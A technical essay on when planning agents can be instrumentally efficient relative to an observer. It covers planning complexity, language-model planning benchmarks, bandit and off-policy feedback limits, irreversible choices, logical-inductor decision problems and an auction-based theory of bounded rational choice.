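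Even when an agent knows every action it can take, the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to finish. A policy must also specify how the agent responds to events. If each action can turn out in two ways, and the agent can respond differently to each history, a policy has to include an action for each of 1,048,575 situations. The number of possible policies then has more than a million digits.

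These numbers alone don't make planning hard. A grid of 20 by 20 city blocks has about 138 billion routes between opposite corners that never head away from the destination, but only 441 intersections. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the fastest route, works outward from the start and records the fastest way to reach each intersection. It can then ignore every slower way of getting there, which eliminates billions of routes without examining them. An observer with the same map and travel times can't find a faster route.

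Google Maps may still give bad directions. A commenter on Arbital suggested it as a real example of instrumental efficiency, then withdrew the suggestion, guessing that when its directions look stupid, they are stupid about 40% of the time. A driver may know that a bridge is closed, or may care about something other than travel time.

### An agent that has every idea the observer has

An efficient agent must do at least as well as every plan in the nameable set N, so the observer needs only one better plan to show that the agent is not efficient. Suppose the observer can name 100 alternatives, and each has an independent 1% chance of beating the agent's plan. The chance that at least one of them is better is then 63%. If plans are easy to check, as when anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, the observer can go through all 100 and find any that beat the agent's plan. If plans are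 hard to check, the observer can still list all 100 but can't tell which, if any, are better.

An agent can meet this demanding standard without finding the best possible plan. Suppose its considered set contains every plan in N, and it ranks those plans at least as well as the observer can. Then the agent has already compared any plan the observer proposes with its chosen plan and found the proposal no better. If the observer had a good reason to disagree, the observer would be ranking the two plans better than the agent does, which contradicts the assumption. So no plan in N is better than the agent's plan.

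This inclusion argument is the best reason to expect instrumental efficiency from a very capable agent, because N is usually tiny compared with the space of plans. Someone who thinks about a problem for five minutes may come up with a dozen plans. An agent that considers the same dozen and judges them well is efficient relative to that person, even if it misses nearly all of the other 10^20 plans.

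The agent doesn't have to examine each plan in N separately, as long as it evaluates or correctly rules out every one. If it has found a 50-kilometer route, and a certain town is 30 kilometers from both the start and the destination, it can reject every route through that town at once.

### Where the argument can fail

An agent may never think of a plan that it could understand, as the paperclip maker never thought of the railway site. More computing power might not have helped, because the agent might have used it to compare the sites near the port in more detail. Even chess engines that search millions of positions sometimes miss an idea that a person finds. An observer is more likely to name a better plan that the agent missed when the observer is all of humanity, because N then includes the ideas of billions of people with different jobs and local knowledge.

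Evaluating a plan can also take too long. Suppose simulating one factory site takes an hour and the agent must decide within a day. It can simulate only 24 sites, so it needs a quick rule for choosing them, and that rule may leave out the railway site. An observer who has already spent a year studying the railway site doesn't need such a rule to consider it.

Finally, considering more plans gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the agent and the observer both consider the best plan. The observer compares it with 10 worse plans and has a 1% chance of overrating each of them enough to prefer it. If these errors are independent, the observer picks the best plan 90% of the time. The agent has only a 0.1% chance of such an error for each worse plan, but it considers 10,000 of them, so it picks the best plan about once in 22,000 tries.

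This is another form of the optimizer's curse, and an agent that shrinks its estimates correctly can avoid much of the damage. The mistake may also be harmless if the overrated plans are nearly as good as the best one. But the inclusion argument requires the agent to be a better judge than the observer of both a typical pair of plans and the plan its own search ranked highest, where the agent's errors are likely to be largest.

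### How hard planning can be

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzed a very simple kind of planning. A finite list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "block C is on block A", describes the world. Each action requires some conditions to hold and changes others. The agent knows the starting conditions, nothing happens by chance, and any plan that reaches the goal will do.

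Bylander proved that even deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2^n) with the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

The proof builds planning problems that imitate a computer running a program. The conditions record the contents of each memory cell and what the machine will do next, and each step of the program becomes a few actions. The goal is for the program to answer yes. A method that could solve every planning problem quickly would therefore also quickly answer any question that a computer with modest memory could answer, however long that computer took.

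Lecturers at the University of Basel explain why planning is harder than finding a route. Dijkstra's algorithm also works on planning problems, and its running time is polynomial in the number of states of the world. But 100 yes-or-no conditions allow about 10^30 states, too many for the agent to ever list. Even the shortest plan may be too long to carry out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 64 disks between three pegs takes more than 18 quintillion moves.

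Some restrictions make planning easy. One of them roughly covers the blocks world, a standard test in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The agent can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. However, as Bylander notes, other researchers had shown that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether all such problems can also be solved quickly is the open P versus NP question. So an agent in the blocks world can easily reach the goal, but finding a plan that nobody could improve on may be very hard.

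Planning gets harder when actions have uncertain results. Helmert and Röger (2025) report in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that such planning is EXP-complete if the agent can see everything that happens, and 2-EXP-complete if it can see only part of it. These classes allow exponential and doubly exponential time, respectively. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves an EXP-complete problem, whether or not P equals NP.

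All these results describe the worst case. Bylander acknowledged that methods without guarantees may solve most of the problems an agent faces, and had shown elsewhere that most planning problems drawn from certain distributions are easy.

The results also apply to observers. Bylander remarked that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, and that robots presumably don't either. If nobody can find the best route through a thousand addresses, the agent's route may be imperfect and still better than any that a particular observer can name. Worst-case hardness therefore means that the agent cannot guarantee its efficiency by always finding the best plan, but it doesn't refute a claim of relative efficiency.

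When a problem is hard, an observer who got a plan without searching for it can still have an advantage over the agent. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers and asks an agent to factor the result already knows the answer. Similarly, a new manager may inherit an excellent delivery route that drivers have improved over thirty years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some more precise estimates of how hard planning is lost their support in October 2026. Bäckström and Jonsson's *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* showed that nearly all of the hard cases in Bylander's classification take time exponential in the number of variables, v, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables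 satisfies a list of conditions that involve at most three variables each.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. Anthropic's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and it also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

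Bäckström and Jonsson's lower bounds based on the hypothesis, or on its stronger variant, therefore no longer show that planning needs exponential time. The refutation doesn't show that planning is fast, because their proofs turn 3-SAT problems into planning problems and not the reverse. A fast planner would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, but a fast method for 3-SAT need not solve planning problems. They also link one kind of planning to graph coloring, the problem of coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A planner that took much less than 2^(v/2) steps would give a faster coloring method than any known when they wrote, and this result still holds. Bylander's classifications don't depend on the hypothesis.

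The refutation also makes no difference to planning in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Language models on planning problems

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests whether language models can search these spaces well. It uses 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, coordinating planetary rovers and delivering packages. Each model received the rules and the problem in a formal language, had one attempt, and could not use tools. A program then checked every step of the model's plan, and any valid plan counted, however long it was.

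GPT-5 solved 205 problems. LAMA, a conventional planning program given up to 30 minutes per problem, solved 204. The other two models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 157 and 155. Corrêa and colleagues added newer systems in a 2026 revision of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the conventional planners Scorpion Maidu (234) and DecStar (227).

A planner that solves fewer problems overall can still name many plans that a stronger one fails to find, which matters for the inclusion argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 49 fewer problems than LAMA in total, but in a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 38 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 18. In a floor-painting domain, GPT-5 and LAMA each solved 10 problems, but GPT-5 solved three that LAMA could not, so LAMA must have solved three that GPT-5 could not.

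Familiar words also helped the models find plans. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, leaving the logic unchanged, GPT-5's score fell to 152 and DeepSeek R1's to 93, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only to 146. The change does not affect LAMA.

Instrumental efficiency requires good plans, not just valid ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) used blocks-world problems whose shortest solution could be calculated from a formula. In the simplest version, each block the agent needs is in a separate tower. Removing each block above a needed one takes two actions, and so does stacking each needed block after the first. So if the agent needs two blocks, one under seven others and one under three, the shortest plan takes 22 actions.

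Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 needed blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. A*, a search method that guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within 60 seconds. Gemini wrote about 47 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per step of the optimal plan, which suggests that it followed a procedure rather than comparing vast numbers of plans. Over the whole set, however, about 58% of its plans were valid but only 21% were optimal.

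The researchers then put two needed blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer treat the towers separately. It still produced valid plans about 58% of the time, but only 10% were optimal, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. So even on problems it could solve, the model was not instrumentally efficient relative to anyone who knew the better method.

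Language models can also write programs that do the searching. In *GenePlan* (2026), a model repeatedly improved programs that each solve one type of planning problem. The programs' plans scored 0.91 on average, where an optimal plan scores 1 and one that costs 10% more scores about 0.91. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, scored 0.93 with 30 minutes per problem. On Corrêa's *leaderboard*, GPT-5 wrote 25 rules per domain for estimating which states are close to the goal, and a conventional search using the best rule in each domain solved 450 of 720 problems. Jendrik Seipp, one of Corrêa's coauthors, argued at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using models this way is faster and cheaper than having them plan directly, and can preserve guarantees that a plan is optimal.

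All of these problems come with a complete list of actions and their exact effects. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) is a little closer to ordinary planning because an agent must first discover which software tools are available in a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 52% and GPT-5.4-Mini on 3%. But the tools already exist, so even this test doesn't measure whether an agent would invent a new kind of action, as the engineer did with the sixth reactor.

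### Forecasters also search

Forecasting can also require search, because a forecaster may need to come up with explanations. To predict whether a bank will fail, an analyst may have to think of the possibility that its largest borrower is fictitious. For this reason, Arbital's argument for efficient estimates includes the assumption that people have no useful hypotheses that the agent lacks.

The objection is correct, but a missing idea does less harm to a forecast than to a plan. A planner can't build a factory on a site that nobody has thought of, but a forecaster can make some allowance for causes they have overlooked. Suppose one in fifty banks of a certain kind fails each year, sometimes because of frauds that nobody suspected. A forecaster who never thinks of fraud can still give each bank a 2% chance of failure and be right on average. The analyst who investigates the borrower will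 do better, so the forecaster isn't efficient relative to the analyst.

Some choices come with a short list of options, such as a football coach's choice on fourth down, while some forecasts do not. A forecaster asked what will replace the lithium battery has to think of the candidates, but can still put a 30% chance on "something I haven't thought of", which may turn out to be right.

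## Feedback on forecasts and on plans

Suppose a hundred analysts each estimate the chance that a bank will fail this year. At the end of the year, we can score all hundred estimates by whether the bank failed, including the ones nobody used. A company that compares a hundred factory sites and builds on one gets much less feedback, because it learns only how that site turned out.

### Seeing one result instead of all of them

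Suppose an agent chooses among K options in each of T rounds, and each choice brings a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option chosen every round. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Kocák and Carpentier, 2023) gives the lowest regret that any method can guarantee against the worst possible sequence of losses. This regret grows like √(T ln K) if the agent sees every option's loss after each round, and like √(TK) if it sees only the loss of the option it chose. For 10,000 rounds and 100 options, these are about 215 and 1,000, up to constant factors.

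A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. The average of n noisy observations is typically off by about 1/√n. An agent that tries each of 100 options 100 times knows their averages to within about 0.1, so it may settle on an option that is 0.1 worse than the best. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to 1,000. An agent that sees every option's result in every round has 10,000 observations of each and knows the averages to within about 0.01, which would add up to only 100. The ln K term roughly doubles that 100, because one of the 100 options will probably, by luck, look better than it is.

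The gap widens as the list of options grows. With 10,000 options, the figures are about 303 and 10,000. The second is no guarantee, since no agent can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. An agent that sees every result can therefore consider a very long list of plans with little extra loss, while one that sees only its own results can't even try them all.

Both agents do better under less hostile conditions, but the agent that sees every reward gains more. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) covers the case where each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. An agent that sees every reward can choose the option with the best average so far, and its regret stops growing. The same rule fails for an agent that sees only the rewards of the options it chooses. If a good supplier happens to deliver its first order late, the agent may never use that supplier again and never discover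 its mistake. Better methods keep retrying options that did badly, and their regret grows with the logarithm of T.

Many real choices fall in between, because trying one plan reveals something about similar ones. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) showed that regret depends roughly on the largest number of options that reveal nothing about one another. Suppose 100 factory sites fall into five regions, and building on one site shows how every other site in its region would have done. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret then grows like √(5T), which is about 224 for 10,000 rounds. But if the agent can never see the results of some option, even after choosing it, regret can grow in proportion to T.

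### Judging a plan from records of other plans

Records of what other people did can sometimes replace a trial. A hospital that wants to evaluate a new treatment rule can look for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule prescribes. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and it gets harder as plans get longer. If the people in the records chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, a given plan matches about one record in a million (1 in 2^20).

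Matching runs are rare, so the standard method, importance weighting, counts each one more heavily. At each step, it divides the probability that the plan would take the recorded action by the probability that past behavior would take it. The product of these ratios is the run's weight. In this example, the ratio is 2 at a step where the run follows the plan and 0 where it doesn't, so a run that matches at all 20 steps gets a weight of 2^20, or 1,048,576, and every other run gets 0. The average of the weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the plan's expected reward.

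Being right on average is again not enough. Suppose the plan always earns $1, and the agent has a million recorded runs. There is a 39% chance that no run matches the plan, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 37% chance that exactly one does, which gives $1.05. Otherwise the estimate is $2.10 or more. The agent would need about 100 million runs for a typical error of 10%, and each extra step in the plan doubles that number. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. A popular variant, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs, can need about 2^H runs just to reduce its error by a constant factor.

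Developers of language models have the same difficulty when they train a model on outputs from an earlier version. Each token is a step, and an output can contain thousands of tokens. If the new version makes every token 1% more likely than the old one, an output of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that multiplying the probability ratios for every token makes training unstable, and proposes limiting the weights according to how much text came before.

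An agent can do much better if it knows some of the problem's structure. Suppose a delivery van always passes a depot after step 10, and what happens afterward doesn't depend on how it got there. The agent can then judge the two halves of the plan separately, and each half matches one run in 1,024. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) identifies conditions under which the variance of estimates from methods that exploit structure grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially. It also shows that these methods do not always reduce the variance.

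Records can be inadequate even for short plans. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that testing a fixed treatment rule on patient records uses only a small fraction of the patients, who are usually unrepresentative because their stays in intensive care were very short. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a Korean registry to evaluate computer-generated rules for giving stroke patients drugs against blood clots. Each patient's treatment involved only two decisions, but doctors chose some drugs far more often than others. After weighting, the records of 44,894 patients carried about as much information as the records of 94 would have.

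Rhee therefore used a method that fits a model to estimate how well each policy would do. By the usual measures, a computer's policy seemed to beat the doctors', and in one version the result looked highly significant. But sicker patients had received more intensive treatment and also had worse outcomes. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage fell by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Without this adjustment, the evaluation could easily have persuaded an observer that the computer's policy was better.

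If nobody has ever taken an action, there are no records of it to reweight. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that, in this case, more records of the same behavior do not guarantee a correct estimate. Even with a million records of factories beside ports, the paperclip maker could not predict how a factory beside the railway would do unless it also had a model that connected the two.

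### Choices that cannot be undone

In the examples with repeated rounds, a bad trial wastes one round, but some actions remove the chance to try anything else. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors that lock behind whoever enters. Behind one, it will receive $1 a day forever, and behind the other, nothing. A forecaster who only has to predict which door pays gives each a 50% chance, for a squared error of 0.25. Once the answer is known, the forecaster predicts every later payment correctly, so the total error stays at 0.25. An agent that enters the wrong door can also predict every later payment correctly, but it misses out on $1 a day forever.

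Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the agent enters the left door with probability p, its average reward is a fraction p of the best possible reward when the left door pays, and 1 − p when the right door pays. At least one of these fractions is one-half or less, so no agent can average close to the best possible reward in both worlds.

The forecaster's success extends well beyond this example. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff proved that an ideal predictor makes a limited total error on any sequence that a computer program could generate. The predictor considers every program that could produce the data, and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound for sequences with no randomness. If the shortest program that produces the sequence is K bits long, the probabilities that the predictor gives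 to wrong symbols add up to at most K ln 2, even if the sequence never ends. For a program of 1,000 bits, this total is at most about 693, so the predictor gives the right symbol a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times. A similar bound covers random sequences whose probabilities a program can compute.

No real forecaster can run every program, and approximations have a weaker guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers predictors whose average performance falls short of the ideal by a small amount η. Their total error in any one environment is still finite, but the bound includes an extra term of order η × 2^K, which is enormous when K is 1,000. But when environments are averaged according to their starting weights, the extra error is only of order η. A practical forecaster may therefore do very well on average and still do badly in rare, complicated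 environments.

Even the ideal guarantee fails for agents. Marcus Hutter showed this in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) with a choice between heaven and hell, much like the two doors. He also showed that weak feedback can lead to many mistakes even when every choice is reversible. For example, if a safe has a million possible codes, an agent that is told the right code after its first attempt fails at most once, but an agent that learns only that each attempt was wrong may fail 999,999 times. Specifying the code takes only about 20 bits, but the number of failures can approach 2^20.

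None of this refutes instrumental efficiency relative to an observer who knows no more about the doors than the agent does. But an observer who watched somebody else go in can name a better choice, and the agent can't find that choice by experimenting because it gets only one try.

### The danger of trying everything

A more forgiving standard ignores past mistakes and compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent stuck behind the wrong door is behaving optimally by this standard. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) called an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall approaches zero only on average over time.

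Even this is hard to achieve. Suppose one button pays 50 cents a day and another pays nothing. In one possible world, these payments never change. In another, pressing the worthless button for long enough unlocks $1 a day forever. In the first world, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop testing the worthless button for long periods, because each test costs too much. But the second world could look exactly like the first until the agent stops these tests, with the reward becoming available only then, so the agent would never find it.

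Lattimore and Hutter used this argument to prove that, for any computable discount function, no agent following a fixed, nonrandom rule can be strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They also proved that no computable rule can be even weakly optimal in all of them. For an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate, they constructed a weakly optimal policy, but no computer could carry it out.

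Random exploration removes the first obstacle. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) described an agent that explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring shrinks toward zero, but it never stops exploring entirely. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t on day t will explore infinitely many times. They proved that their agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if it does not become ever more farsighted.

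A later paper by the same three researchers, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), proves that such an agent must try everything, over and over. If it gave up on some course of action for good, it would ignore a possible world in which one more attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. But if a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to do anything that could destroy it. In the real world, the second outcome would mean losing most of its abilities.

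The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives nearly the maximum reward forever. It also applies only to agents that are required to be optimal in every computable world. An agent that weighs the likely benefit of an experiment against the risk may sensibly stop exploring, but some of its beliefs about untried actions may then be wrong.

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions from somebody who already understands them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations. They proved that, even when some errors are permanent, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. This result is close to instrumental efficiency relative to the mentor, but the agent only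 has to match what the mentor would do, not every plan the mentor could name.

The guarantee requires that what the agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones, and it can take a very long time to become useful. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret grows as T^(21/22), barely slower than T.

### Beliefs about actions that the agent never takes

If an agent used its own program to work out what each action would lead to, instead of experimenting, it would in practice have to guess the results of calculations too long to finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for making such guesses. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about the results of long computations, and improves these probabilities over time. The probabilities act as prices in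 a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run quickly can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is therefore a mathematical version of an efficient market, applied to logic.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such an agent can still fail at a trivial choice. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff according to the inductor. Suppose one trader, who owns most of the money in the market, bets that taking $5 yields $5 and that taking $10 yields nothing. The agent then takes the $5. The first bet is correct, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round, so the agent may keep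 taking $5 forever, even though all its beliefs about what actually happens are accurate.

Cancelled bets leave the same gap in a decision market, and the usual remedy in both cases is to take every action occasionally. The trader's bet on $10 would then sometimes count and lose money, and the agent would learn to take the $10 nearly every time. But Garrabrant noted that the agent would also occasionally take disastrous actions.

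Occasional experiments can also mislead the agent. Suppose it also receives $100 times the probability that the inductor gave beforehand to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 will end up with about $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 will end up with about $10. But a random experiment doesn't change the earlier prediction, so the agent's experiments always show that taking the $10 pays $5 more. It learns to take the $10 and misses the large reward. Philosophers disagree about whether taking the $10 is a mistake, since the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses. But an agent that could commit in advance would do better by committing to the $5.

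Garrabrant's second obstacle is that an agent can do worse by learning something before it chooses. Suppose it sees a coin flip and then chooses between $5 and $10. If the coin lands heads, it also receives $100 if a powerful predictor, who hasn't seen the coin, is sure that the agent would have taken $5 on tails. The best policy is to take $5 on tails and $10 on heads, which earns $57.50 on average. But an agent that sees tails gains nothing by taking $5, so it takes $10 either way and earns $10. With an ordinary coin, the agent could avoid this by choosing its whole policy using its beliefs from before the flip. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same when the result of a calculation replaces the coin flip, because a logical inductor has no comparable earlier beliefs to use.

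A commenter replied that an agent can solve the original $5 and $10 problem by proving what each action would yield. Another agreed but pointed out that the example stands for harder decisions, where the agent doesn't have time to prove this. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later proposed a criterion for rational choice that relies on testing claims about actions.

### Cheap trials and slow forecasts

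Simulators remove much of the planner's disadvantage. A chess program that plays against itself can make a terrible move a million times without doing any harm. It can also return to the same position and try every other move, so it sees the results of moves it would not have played. A million runs of a 20-step plan may take a computer only seconds. Where the rules are exact and the simulator follows them, irreversible actions are not a problem and the agent is limited mainly by computing power.

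Outside games, the simulator may be wrong. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a new language model agent in a simulator trained on records of older agents. This avoids importance weights, but the simulator still has to extrapolate what follows an action that no older agent took. Picking the plan with the best simulated result also brings back the optimizer's curse. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include, however safe the laboratory was.

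Forecasters can also wait a very long time for feedback. Suppose one says that a kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, another says 2%, and the second is right. It would take more than 700 years before we could expect the record to favor the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Today's forecasters will learn almost nothing from a forecast about the year 2100, even though they will all eventually be scored on it. Solomonoff's bound doesn't help either, because it assumes the predictor sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

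Some plans, by contrast, get as much feedback as forecasts do. A small investor who sells 100 shares today can use tomorrow's price to calculate what keeping them would have earned, because the sale hardly affected the price. A fund that sells 10 million shares can't do this, because its own sale affects tomorrow's price.

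## An auction among proposals that yields efficient choices

In Garrabrant's example, an agent could keep taking $5 instead of $10 because one trader bet that the $10 would yield nothing, and the agent never tested this. Suppose the agent let its advisers bid for control of the choice. An adviser who expected $10 from taking the $10 would outbid one who expected $5 from taking the $5, so the agent would take the $10 and find out who was right. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) builds on this idea to give a theory of choice for agents with limited computing power. This theory is probably the closest thing to an efficient market for actions.

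### Recommendations with promises attached

The agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite list of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have yielded, and the theory doesn't assume that this question has an answer.

A hypothesis is a rule that recommends one option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. A hypothesis that covers only one rare kind of decision can promise a reward of zero in all other rounds, as Oesterheld explained in an interview with Filan (2023).

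Promises make the tests fair. Suppose half of all rounds are poor, with a choice between 0.3 and 0.5, and half are rich, with a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One rule always takes the larger number. Another takes the larger number in poor rounds but the smaller one in rich rounds. If the agent happens to test the better rule in poor rounds and the worse rule in rich ones, the better rule earns 0.5 and the worse rule earns 0.6, so the agent prefers the worse rule. With promises, the better rule can promise 0.5 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and the agent only checks whether it earns what it promised.

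The theory makes two demands on the agent. Let e_t be the agent's own estimate of its reward in round t, and r_t the reward it gets. The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run:

lim sup (1/T) Σ (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0, summing over rounds 1 to T as T grows.

The average overestimate must eventually fall below any positive margin and stay there. An agent that chooses badly can meet this requirement by making low estimates, so the theory also restricts when the agent may ignore a proposal that promises more.

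Let h_t be what hypothesis h promises in round t. The agent rejects h whenever h_t > e_t. It may do so infinitely often only if it has tested h by taking the recommended options, and the rewards have fallen ever further short of the promises. If M is the set of test rounds, the record of h is

R_T = Σ (r_t − h_t), summing over the rounds in M up to T,

and R_T must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects h. A single bad result isn't enough, because it might be bad luck. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both demands, for every hypothesis in a set H, a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for H.

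### The auction, round by round

To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues describe one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the smaller of its promise and its balance. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

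Suppose hypothesis A always promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6, while B always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2. Let each start with a balance of 1 to keep the early rounds simple, though in the paper they start at zero. A is first on the list and B second, so their allowances in round n are 1/n and 1/(4n).

| Round | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Reward | B's balance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
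| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | B | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.550 | A | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.675 | B | 0.2 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.283 | A | 0.6 | 0.346 |

B loses 0.7 in the first round and can't afford to outbid A in the second. By round 3 its allowance lets it outbid A, and it loses most of its money again. It next wins in rounds 13, 63 and 311, each wait about five times as long as the one before. B wins only seven of the first 10,000 rounds. The agent's average reward is 0.5997, almost the 0.6 it would have earned by always following A.

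The same bookkeeping works for an infinite list of hypotheses. No balance falls below zero, so total winning bids can exceed total rewards by at most the allowances the agent has handed out. In the paper's example, these allowances total about 16 over the first 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round, and the average keeps shrinking. But each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often must therefore have lost an unlimited amount of money in tests.

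This auction has most of the features that let traders correct a share price. Suppose the best hypothesis so far delivers 0.6, and a new one recommends an option worth 0.8. If the new one promises 0.7, it wins and gains 0.1 every round, until a rival recommends the same option and promises 0.75. With enough competition, the winning bid approaches 0.8 and the profit disappears. Each winning bid changes the agent's action as well as its estimate, and the reward shows whether the promise was kept. A winning hypothesis could therefore move the factory, whereas the observer who knew about the railway site could only give advice.

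### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's first theorem is that a program can run such an auction with little extra computation. Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses in H, and each needs at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t. Then some BRIA for H needs only on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow almost as slowly as one likes. The computation stays within this bound because the auction admits hypotheses gradually and runs only a few at a time.

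According to the second theorem, an agent can be a BRIA only relative to hypotheses that compute a little less than it does. A hypothesis with enough time to run the agent's own program could always recommend an option that the agent was about to pass over, and promise a reward of 1. If the agent kept facing real choices and kept estimating less than 1, it would reject this hypothesis again and again without ever testing it.

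The third theorem is about rewards. Suppose that in every round some option is sure to pay at least L_t if the agent takes it, and that a program within the time limit can identify the option and calculate L_t. Then

lim inf (1/T) Σ (r_t − L_t) ≥ 0,

so in the long run the agent earns at least as much, on average, as the guaranteed amounts. To prove it, consider the hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises L_t. It never breaks a promise, so its record never falls below zero, and the agent may reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always at least L_t. Because the agent doesn't overestimate on average, its rewards must keep up with its estimates. In the choice between $5 and $10, a BRIA therefore learns to take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

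Few real plans guarantee a reward, but another theorem covers rewards that are unpredictable apart from their averages. Suppose one option is a bet that gives a reward of 1 if a very distant binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other gives a known reward x. Nobody has time to compute the digit. A hypothesis can still estimate the bet's reward at 0.49, and if the digits are as random as they look, the average reward over many tests will exceed that estimate. The agent learns to take the bet when x is below one half and the known reward when x is above it.

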